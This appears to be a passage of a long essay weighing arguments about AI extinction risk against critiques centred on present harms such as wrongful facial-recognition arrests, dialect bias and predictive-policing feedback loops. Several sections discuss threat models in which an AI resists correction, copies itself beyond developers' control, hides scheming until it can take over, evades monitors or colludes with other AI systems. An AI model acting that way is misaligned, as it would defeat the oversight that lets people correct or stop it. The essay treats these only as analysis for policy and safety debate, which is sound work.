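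Insurance fails for the same reason. An insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, and it would never pay a claim for extinction. A company that doubled the risk of extinction while reducing its number of small accidents could therefore expect a lower premium. Bostrom made a similar point about betting: only a fool would bet on extinction, since nobody could collect.

Unlike ordinary polluters, managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But a manager who weighs only a few lives against a fortune will accept far more risk than someone who weighs eight billion, and may believe that a rival would take the risk anyway.

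The usual proposal is to regulate in advance. A government can require a licence and a safety review before a company trains or releases a system, much as it does before an operator loads fuel into a reactor. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has instead proposed changing liability law so that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Companies would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe that would leave no courts to hold them liable. This works only if such accidents happen first and judges can tell how close they came to disaster.

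Finally, developers would lose the ability to repair a system after release. Software companies release products with faults and correct them later, and AI developers do the same with today's models. They could not do this with a system that resisted correction or had copied itself onto computers they did not control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, warns against trusting a repair mechanism too much. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander that engineers could update by radio. After six years on Mars, its battery was failing, and in November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

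Engineers who can't count on repairs build in wide safety margins. They design a bridge, for example, to carry several times its heaviest expected load. To set a margin, they must know what they are measuring. Nuclear engineers know the rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs away, and can stay well below it. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (a book discussed below) that nobody knows where the corresponding line is for AI. A wide margin would then mean stopping well short of the lowest credible estimate of that line, and companies that believe a higher estimate will resent stopping so early.

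Even a known margin protects people only if they respect it. According to a participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, at least two Soviet specialists had worked out how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and relied on a prohibition in the manual, but the control room did not display the figure operators needed to obey it.

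### The first-attempt argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave these worries their best-known form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the development of AI into a time before and a time after some system becomes able to kill everyone. Until then, engineers can test their methods, see them fail and try others. Once a system has that ability, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can therefore learn only from weaker systems, but their methods must hold for a stronger one. In a passage that Adler quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that these methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

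Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would solve the problem if they had enough time and unlimited attempts, as they did with flight, where inventors jumped off hills and sometimes died, and others learned from what went wrong. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of difficulties, Yudkowsky likewise denied that any of them would be impossible for human science to solve in a hundred years.

They distrust tests on weaker systems because behaviour depends on opportunity. The book's online supplement, which a participant reprints in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, gives the example of Bob, a co-worker you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You first make him mock dictator of your town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople could still have overpowered him, so a would-be tyrant would have behaved well too.

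The argument combines two difficulties that people often confuse. The first is having only one attempt. If a design has an even chance of working, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, while a single attempt gives 50%. The second is a change in conditions between testing and use. If a product passes 1,000 independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for use under the test conditions.

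| | Use closely resembles the tests | Use differs from the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can try again | A new toaster | The Mars Observer probe |
| Nobody affected can try again | A drink that would be fatal if poisoned | An AI able to defeat humanity |

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Investigators think fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics very well and had experience with earlier probes, but no ground test reproduced those eleven months. NASA could still investigate the loss and send other probes.

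*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. The drinker could not try again if the water were poisoned, yet nobody worries, because it almost certainly isn't. Irreversibility makes a failure worse without making it more likely. To argue that the first attempt will probably fail, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the change of conditions and reasons to think that existing methods won't work after it.

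Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. Before the first moon landing, NASA worked through enough similar problems at lower stakes to be fairly confident. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can do this when they have robust tools and strong theories, but deny that AI developers have either. The two sides therefore disagree about how closely safe tests can resemble dangerous use.

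Much of the argument online has been about a different claim, that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing. The discussion of *Irretrievability* includes a complaint by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that Yudkowsky slips into making this claim. Samuel Marks objects there that AI may start to deceive people before it is good at deception, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem. Yudkowsky now says plainly that earlier work helps, as NASA's experience helped the Mars Observer get most of the way to Mars before the mission failed. But he thinks AI researchers won't learn enough. As another participant observes, stories about spacecraft can't show how much will carry over from weak AI systems to strong ones.

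### Checkpoints and gradual improvement

Some critics think people would have many opportunities to prevent such a contest, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out as the "checkpoints" objection in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On this view, people could choose differently at each of several stages. They would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy until it no longer needed human workers, let the superintelligence get access to weapons, and fail to turn it off.

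The psychologist Steven Pinker says that if a malevolent, all-powerful computer would be a threat, "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them and would switch off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious users.

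Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after superintelligence would help, because such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and leave copies of itself in many places. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence. It doesn't show that a real system would go from needing people to outwitting them without a long period in between. The argument from dependence also has a weakness. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep people alive only until machines can do their work, and a patient AI could wait until then to act against them.

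The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to avoid building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either. Large models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. The evidence of danger was weaker then than it might be at a later checkpoint, but the commercial rewards were also smaller, so the temptation to continue could grow along with the evidence.

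Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI to become safe in the way jet travel did. In 1925 nobody could have explained how to carry hundreds of passengers safely across an ocean at nearly the speed of sound, because nobody had yet built a jet engine. Engineers achieved it through decades of careful refinement, without a special recipe for safety. When LeCun made this comparison in 2024, he expected AI to take years to become as clever as a cat and longer to match people, with engineers making it safer along the way. Progress has been much faster, which leaves engineers less time but doesn't refute the comparison. The comparison is weaker in assuming that designers survive a failure and can fix what went wrong. They can after an air crash, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this will stop being true with AI.

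*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for describing reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the many that worked. In the discussion below it, an alignment researcher also questions the story of Bob, arguing that companies won't promote an AI from mock dictator of a town to real dictator of a country. They will use it as an intern, then as a junior employee and a manager, and perhaps eventually as a mayor. Throughout these years, the AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly while doing everything else imperfectly. The researcher expects to see increasingly large failures long before anything could kill everyone. People might explain those failures away, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

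A participant replies that monitoring faces its real test only when an AI is able to take over. Researchers may catch and correct a hundred schemes in weaker systems and still miss a stronger system's brief thought that it can't win yet. Adler makes the related point that a plan to detect trouble early and shut the system down requires the detection to work the first time. He says he is torn, because he feels that extra safeguards ought to help.

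Using several safeguards helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer has three, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. If one cause defeats all three, such as an AI clever enough to understand how each works, the chance is still about 10%. Yudkowsky is right to call the whole arrangement a single attempt, but that doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth.

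### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from the same uncertainty in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and recommend nearly the opposite policy. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments can do this by strengthening computer security and public health, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and ensuring many people know how to defend against misuse. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies, arguing that the knowledge needed to build it will spread anyway and that one fault can affect everyone if they all depend on the same few systems.

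They also expect AI to enter important work slowly, because organisations take years to change how they operate and an AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before getting major ones. If that is right, ordinary trial and error will mostly be enough, and harsh measures against superintelligence would concentrate power for little benefit.

The obvious reply is that nobody recovers from extinction. That is a good objection to relying on repair, but a much weaker one to the other half of resilience, which is making attacks harder. A person or machine trying to kill everyone has to succeed everywhere, and better defences against disease or computer intrusion make that less likely. Governments can build those defences before any disaster, so in Bostrom's terms they are proactive.

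Carlsmith reaches a similar policy from the opposite direction. He calls the ability to kill or disempower everyone a "decisive strategic advantage", and thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has it. They could do this by spreading power widely and continuing to improve their defences. If they succeeded, survival would never depend on one system's good intentions.

People may need other AI systems to defend them. For example, only another superintelligence might be able to stop a superintelligent hacker. The defenders and the attacker could then have a decisive advantage together that none of them had alone, and people would be relying on them not to cooperate. Carlsmith suggests denying them private ways to communicate, which he expects to become difficult once they work in settings that people can't follow. Systems could also seek power at about the same time without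 any agreement, for instance if a war gave them all the same opportunity. Resilience can postpone the critical attempt or make it depend on the behavior of many systems, but it avoids the attempt only if people and simpler tools can prevent AI systems from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Speed, warning and the power to stop

A Lawfare review of the book judges its thesis unproven, partly because so much depends on what happens before the first superhuman AI arrives. One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* treats this as a problem in control theory, in which people lose control of a system if it drifts off course faster than they can correct it.

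For LeCun's method to work, change must therefore be slow enough to leave time to respond, not just gradual. When Germany invaded France in 1940, its troops crossed the Ardennes one unit after another, and the French could watch them come but had no time to build new fortifications. In the discussion of *A non-review*, a defender of gradual improvement assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete quadruples every year. At that rate it doubles in six months, so a six-month inquiry would explain the failure of a system half as capable, by this measure, as the newest ones. Its lessons might still apply, but the inquiry would have to finish before a failure too large to survive.

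The first-attempt argument also depends on an assumption about speed, though a less extreme one than critics often suppose. Yudkowsky needs the dangerous stage to arrive before people have understood the previous one, but he doesn't need superintelligence to appear overnight. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, guesses that a takeover would be about three times less likely if researchers had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability. If that guess is roughly right, a few years could matter more than philosophical agreement about what counts as a first attempt.

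A slow danger can still give no warning. Fuel leaked inside the Mars Observer for months, and no sensor detected it. Checkpoints and gradual improvement work only if dangerous tendencies become visible while the damage is still limited. There is some reason to expect this even of a scheming AI. If it thinks its developers will soon replace it with a more powerful model, it may attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, and people would probably see the attempt fail. Pessimists must assume instead that such systems will wait, perhaps for a successor that shares their aims, or that developers will fix the visible symptom and leave the cause. Recent incidents and evaluations can help decide between these possibilities, though no test on a weak system can show that a strong one won't wait.

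Finally, somebody must be able to stop AI development. Schmidt's question assumed that people could turn off a dangerous AI after noticing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that by then it would be too late. Yet their remedy is an international treaty that restricts research on superintelligence and monitors the most powerful chips. The treaty would add enforcement to Pinker's advice, but it would require governments to recognise the danger and cooperate, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they will do either. To keep the option of stopping, a government has to know where those chips are before it knows whether it will need to turn them off.

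## The reply that present injustice is already severe

Critics of the extinction argument point to people whom AI is already hurting. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made this case in an interview that Slate (2023) aired on 12 May. She said that AI already threatened the existence of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe, or harmed them in other ways. She argued that waiting for a danger that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to others "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person". Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces the passage.

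The same month, Fast Company asked Meredith Whittaker about Geoffrey Hinton's remark that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. Whittaker called Hinton's remark "stunning", as Hasnain quotes in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*.

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini showed with Gebru in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she argues that AI can kill a person without being superintelligent. Police software may pick out the wrong suspect, for example, or a self-driving car may fail to detect a pedestrian.

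AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, a repost from the same extract, describes slower harms, such as software that denies a patient a transplant or a tenant a home. Buolamwini uses the sociologist Johan Galtung's term "structural violence" for the way institutions keep people from meeting their basic needs, and writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly". She doesn't object to preventing deadly AI, and she supports a ban on autonomous weapons. She also suggests that companies afraid their products will end humanity could decline to release them.

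### Three recent cases

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a bank fraud suspect when a facial recognition search led them to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her on 14 July. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she says she had never been. According to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people*, she had been depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee when police believed she was in Fargo. The case against her ended on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. A&E reports that, by her account, she lost her rented home, car, dog, health insurance and Social Security income.

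The facial-recognition match was not the only cause of Lipps's jailing. Fargo's police chief told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI" to identify her (CNN report, carried by KEYT). Lipps disputes that they had corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police have acknowledged investigative errors, and she is seeking $10 million (Lacsina, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*). Without the facial-recognition search, Fargo police would hardly have suspected a stranger in Tennessee, and if they had checked her bank records first, they probably would not have had her arrested.

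In a similar case in Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The department's policy allowed officers to use a facial recognition match only as a lead. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

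AI's contribution to the deadliest case is much harder to determine. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), describes an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff reportedly used Maven, a system made by Palantir, to choose targets in minutes instead of hours, and wrongly assumed it would flag errors in their intelligence. On this account, people supplied the faulty information, and AI sped up the targeting and gave staff misplaced confidence in that information. Analysts working at the old pace might or might not have caught the mistake.

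ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists American arrests linked to facial recognition, three of them in 2025. The list can include only cases where someone discovered that police had used the software. In one Florida case, police gave a match more weight than a man's statement that he had been over 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

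### Severe, certain and unfairly distributed

Critics who call present injustice severe often make four claims without distinguishing them: that each victim's loss is as bad as a loss can be, that the harm is certain, that it falls on people who are already worst off, and that some peoples have already lived through the end of their world.

The claim about each victim's loss is true of the schoolgirls, each of whom lost as much as she would have if everyone else had died too. No court can compensate them. Most of the harms Buolamwini describes are less severe than death, though they may lead to it. Lipps is alive and can sue, but nobody can give her back the months she spent in jail. A defender of the extinction argument can accept all of this, because the value claim depends on scope.

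Buolamwini also argues that existing systems are more dangerous than imagined ones because they are real. This argument confuses how likely a harm is with how large it is. A harm that has already happened has a probability of 100%, but a 10% chance of a much larger one can still be the greater danger. Critics use this reasoning themselves. Marcetic describes an American analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Military planes had taken off before officials checked the report and called off the operation. Since nobody died, Marcetic's fear is about what might have happened.

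Certainty about a harm helps people prevent the next one. Police can see what went wrong in Lipps's case and require officers to check a suspect's alibi. But this certainty improves people's understanding of the danger and its remedies without making the harm a different kind of harm.

The claim about the worst off is based on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off. On this view, an extra $1,000 for a tenant facing eviction does more good than the same sum for her landlord. This gives governments a good reason to address wrongful arrests and denied medical care before inconveniences to the comfortable.

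The severity of present injustice gives people concerned about the poor less reason to ignore extinction, which would kill the poor along with the rich. About a tenth of the world's people live in extreme poverty. A one-in-100,000 risk to all 8.2 billion people means about 82,000 expected deaths, roughly 8,000 of them among the extremely poor. Someone who counted only expected deaths among the extremely poor would still judge that risk worse than the certain deaths of 1,000 of them.

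### Refusing to add up harms

Critics have a better answer in moral theories that limit adding up harms across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a television worker trapped under equipment that keeps giving him painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the worker suffers, and the viewers' disappointments don't combine into one large injury.

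In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) describe African ethical traditions that set a similar limit for a different reason. In these traditions, belonging to a community gives each member supreme value, so it may be wrong to sacrifice one to help many. Jecker and colleagues also defend some partiality towards people now alive, and add that extinction would not wrong the people it prevented from ever existing.

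Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would save 1,000 people who will otherwise certainly die this decade, and the other would remove a risk that everyone dies this decade. Someone who adds up harms across people would compare the total expected deaths, while someone who refuses to add them would compare how much each person stands to gain.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths prevented by removing it | One person's gain in survival from removing it | One victim's gain in survival from the rescue | Choice without adding |
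| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% | Rescue |
| 10% | 820 million | 10% | 90% | Rescue |
| 49% | about 4 billion | 49% | 51% | Rescue |
| 60% | about 4.9 billion | 60% | 40% | Remove the risk |

Someone who adds up harms would remove the risk in every row. The rescued victims gain less as the risk rises because extinction could still kill them. If the risk is 10%, a person the government saves from certain death has only a 90% chance of surviving the decade.

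For the smallest risk, many people will agree that the rescue comes first. Each person outside the group would give up a tiny amount of safety, about as much as they lose by driving several hundred miles, and 1,000 people would live. Putting the rescue first is much harder to defend in the 49% row, where someone who never adds up harms would accept almost even odds of everyone dying to save 1,000 people, and would do the same to save one.

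Philosophers including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have therefore defended limited aggregation, the view that smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. No number of headaches would outweigh a death, but enough cases of paralysis might. A one-in-100,000 chance of death is probably too small to be relevant to certain death, but a 10% chance is plausibly large enough. If so, 8.2 billion people with a 10% chance of dying outweigh the 1,000, and the dispute again depends heavily on how large the risk is.

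Which claim is stronger also depends on when people compare them. Before the search in Fargo, nobody knew that Lipps would be its victim. If about a dozen of 340 million Americans have been wrongfully arrested through facial recognition, the documented risk to any one of them was about one in 25 million. The true risk is certainly higher, especially for some groups. But someone who compares risks in advance, person by person, might well give priority to even a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction.

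Critics can avoid this result by comparing the losses of actual victims afterwards. If police keep using the software carelessly, somebody will almost certainly go to jail for a crime they didn't commit, and that person's complaint will be about being jailed, not about a one-in-25-million risk. This comparison also makes the risk of extinction count for less than many other dangers. If polluted water gave each person on Earth a separate one-in-100,000 chance of dying, about 82,000 people would almost certainly die. A one-in-100,000 chance of extinction has the same expected death toll, but a 99.999% chance that nobody dies.

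The philosopher Emma Curran has argued that future people have only very weak claims to protection from extinction, whether one compares claims in advance or afterwards. Her argument seriously challenges anyone who bases the priority claim on 10^16 future lives, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing the people now alive.

Critics can also answer these calculations by appealing to rights. A person's right not to go to jail without proper evidence is meant to hold even when ignoring it would benefit many others, so the Kentucky judge did not need to know how many criminals the software had caught before ruling on Osorio's arrest. But people presumably also have a right that companies not impose a substantial chance of death on them without their consent. A government with a limited budget may have to choose which right to protect first, but a company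 can respect both by not building the dangerous system and not selling the unreliable one, which is close to what Buolamwini suggests.

### Crary's critique of longtermism

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the New School philosopher Alice Crary criticizes the view, associated with Toby Ord and William MacAskill, that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists typically assume that an impartial observer can measure everyone's well-being, wherever and whenever they live, and compare the totals. Crary rejects this method because she thinks such an observer would miss what makes many present harms unjust.

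Two families may be equally poor, one because of a drought and the other because a government took its land. A survey of their well-being would record no difference. To understand the second family's poverty, an observer needs to know how the law allowed the government to take the land and who profits now. Crary argues that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements seek to change such relationships between those who are harmed and those who benefit, and that longtermists' methods prevent longtermists from recognising either the wrong or the remedy.

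She adds that unjust institutions often work by hiding the suffering they cause, so people who ignore history can end up strengthening them. She also accuses Ord and MacAskill of treating climate change as less urgent because it might "only" kill billions and leave some survivors. She points out that the people already dying from it are disproportionately racialised and Indigenous.

Some effective altruists, members of the philanthropic movement from which longtermism grew, reply that they can also evaluate social movements and use evidence from history or sociology. Crary answers that this won't help as long as they judge everything from a detached viewpoint. She concludes that it is meaningless to ask in the abstract whether adding happy people makes the world better, and that the arithmetic based on that question fails.

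Crary is right that a death toll can't distinguish a massacre from an epidemic, but that doesn't make the toll meaningless. She wants "a just and livable future", which requires people to be alive in it. Her objection is also much weaker against Gowers, who counts only people now alive. A government can recognise a historical wrong and work to repair it, and still need to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that would kill both the victims and the beneficiaries of that wrong.

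One of her examples does identify a serious problem with giving the far future overwhelming weight. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries were generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note saying that their lives were not intrinsically more valuable and that it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first. But if nearly all value lies in the future, people alive today matter mainly for how they affect it, and some affect it much more than others.

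### Who has to survive

Whittaker's remark about the most privileged person raises a related problem. Suppose an AI catastrophe killed the poorest seven billion people and left the richest 1.2 billion with their cities, laboratories and farms. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, because the survivors would have the means to rebuild and eventually reach technological maturity. It would become existential if it killed the rich as well.

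A defender can reply that poor survivors would count too, and that what matters is whether humanity recovers, not who survives. This answers the charge that the definition favours the rich for their own sake. But the definition still puts a catastrophe that kills seven billion people in a different category from one that kills all 8.2 billion. Someone who counts only living people avoids this problem, because for them the smaller catastrophe is about 85% as bad as extinction.

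Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, draw on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter to make a similar charge. Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of human being, the white, bourgeois man, as though he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety researchers recognise only the dangers that would reach him as catastrophes, and classify harms to Black people as bias. They also quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about biometric surveillance and similar dangers and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Human achievements would also cease to matter to anyone after extinction, and that is no reason to care less about wrongful imprisonment now.

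To test their view, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, compared with 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers. If safety papers had named these communities at the same rate as ethics papers, about 40 would have done so. However, only 246 safety papers mentioned harm to any people or social groups, compared with 3,286 ethics papers. Allowing for that difference lowers the expected number to about six.

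Zero is still strikingly low, but most of the gap arises because safety researchers write about models rather than people. The definitions also assign most research on social bias to ethics, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. Only 28 of the safety papers mainly concerned control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so there was little about catastrophe in them either. The counts are good evidence that safety researchers neglect racial harm, but much weaker evidence that they judge whether a harm is catastrophic by who suffers it.

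### Peoples whose world has already ended

The philosopher Kyle Whyte, a citizen of the Potawatomi Nation, wrote in 2018 that some Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopian future. Settlers took their land, broke up their communities and destroyed many of the plants and animals their ways of life depended on. In 1838, a militia forced more than 800 Potawatomi to march from Indiana to what is now Kansas, and about forty died on the way, most of them children.

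Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods discuss genocide in their criticism of existential risk scholarship, *Calamity Theory* (2021). They object that scholars in the field speak of humanity as a whole and fail to recognise that some communities and ways of life are in much greater danger than others. Bostrom made the field easier to criticise in 2002, when he wrote that even the worst disasters so far, including the world wars, were small "in the big picture of things". Jecker and colleagues imagine effective altruists and longtermists using the same phrase to dismiss present harms from AI.

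Genocide is a problem for the extinction argument because it can be irreparable in nearly the same way. If killers destroy an entire people, nobody from that people is left to rebuild its institutions, teach its language or learn from what happened. Outsiders can punish the killers and record what they did, which limits the harm to humanity as a whole but not the harm to the people who died. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944 partly because he thought destroying a nation was a wrong beyond the individual murders. Anyone who agrees with Frick that humanity is valuable for its own sake should find it hard to deny that a people can be too.

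A defender must therefore accept that other losses can also leave their victims unable to recover. But extinction would do this to every people at once, including those who have survived attempts to destroy them. The Potawatomi, for example, still have governments, teach their language and can demand the return of land, and extinction would end all of this.

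## The reply that unjust systems built now become hard to undo

People who survive an injustice can demand that it end, but they may not succeed. Some critics of the extinction argument say that AI makes success less likely because it builds present inequalities into systems that are hard to change. If they are right, irreversibility is not unique to extinction, and it is also a reason to act early against harms that are already happening.

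### Value-lock

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made an early version of this claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They observed that social movements work partly by changing how people write and talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and updated articles about earlier shootings. A language model learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. If that writing came from before such a change, the model would keep repeating the older view, and products built on it would spread that view. Bender and colleagues called this danger "value-lock".

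Their argument relied on the cost of training a large model, which was so high that they doubted even large corporations could retrain often enough to keep up. They thought fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a smaller amount of new data, might help if developers chose the data carefully. Later that year, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) repeated the warning and added that value-lock might impede social movements.

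Value-lock does happen to a model that never sees newer text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. Given the prompt "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

However, the premise about cost has not held up. Developers now replace their leading models several times a year, and the values models express change from version to version, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). The review also found a general tendency towards Western liberal values, which is not the outlook Bender and colleagues feared.

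*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, gives more reason to worry about sameness. It compared the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models differed more from their closest country than any two countries differed from each other. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than people's answers do within any country. Zhang and colleagues shifted some of these values with a prompt and others by retraining, so the values are not permanent, but hundreds of millions of people may be getting advice from a narrow range of outlooks.

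Retraining has also removed open prejudice more successfully than hidden prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises experiments by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when the text mentioned race, but judged speakers harshly when only their dialect suggested it. The retraining itself may cause part of the problem. Developers use "reward models" to score a chatbot's answers during training, and in *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models often gave lower scores to African American Language.

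Recent studies still find the bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found dialect bias in judgements about housing, and the bias extended to Nigerian varieties of English. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reduced it for some traits by fine-tuning, but the improvement was unreliable when a model compared two dialects directly. Developers can correct these models, but they first have to look for the bias, which the people it harms usually can't see.

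### A system that learns from its own decisions

New data can add to the problem with software that predicts crime, because the software learns from crime records and police mostly discover crime where the software has sent them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls.

Suppose one officer covers two districts, North and South. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in North and a black ball for each one in South. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

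In the first case, both districts have equal crime, but police used to patrol North more, so the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black. The officer goes to North about 60% of the time and discovers about 60% of all recorded crime there. On average, the red share stays at 60% however long this continues. The records never show that the districts have equal crime, and the old bias persists even if no officer is still prejudiced.

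Now suppose the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and the officer has an 11% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to North and a 10% chance in South. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should match crime, so North should get 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4%, but it ends up with far more.

| North's share of patrols | North's share of newly recorded crime |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 52.4% |
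| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

North's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the balls already in the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising. In the long run, a difference of one percentage point sends every patrol to North.

If police keep every record, this urn would typically have to grow billions of times larger before North got 90% of patrols. Patrols concentrate much sooner if the crime rates differ more, or if police discard old records so that each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the district with more crime, although its share of the crime justified only 56.7% of them. Replacing old data with new, the obvious remedy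 for value-lock, can therefore make this loop worse.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they come in from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with 11% and 10%, North ends up with 53.6% of patrols, close to the right figure. But this assumes that people report crime equally readily everywhere. In a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, the software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was.

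Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new ball only if the second is the other colour. If North gets 90% of patrols, police would leave out of the data 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in South. New balls then arrive in a ratio of 11 to 10 whatever the urn contains, and patrols settle at 52.4%. Police can filter the data this way without altering the software, and should leave residents' reports unfiltered. The correction does not help if officers search harder in one district than in the other.

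Policing without such software can produce the same feedback loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with "hot spots" policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recorded crime is high. Both developed biases through feedback. The predictive software was fairer on average and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods.

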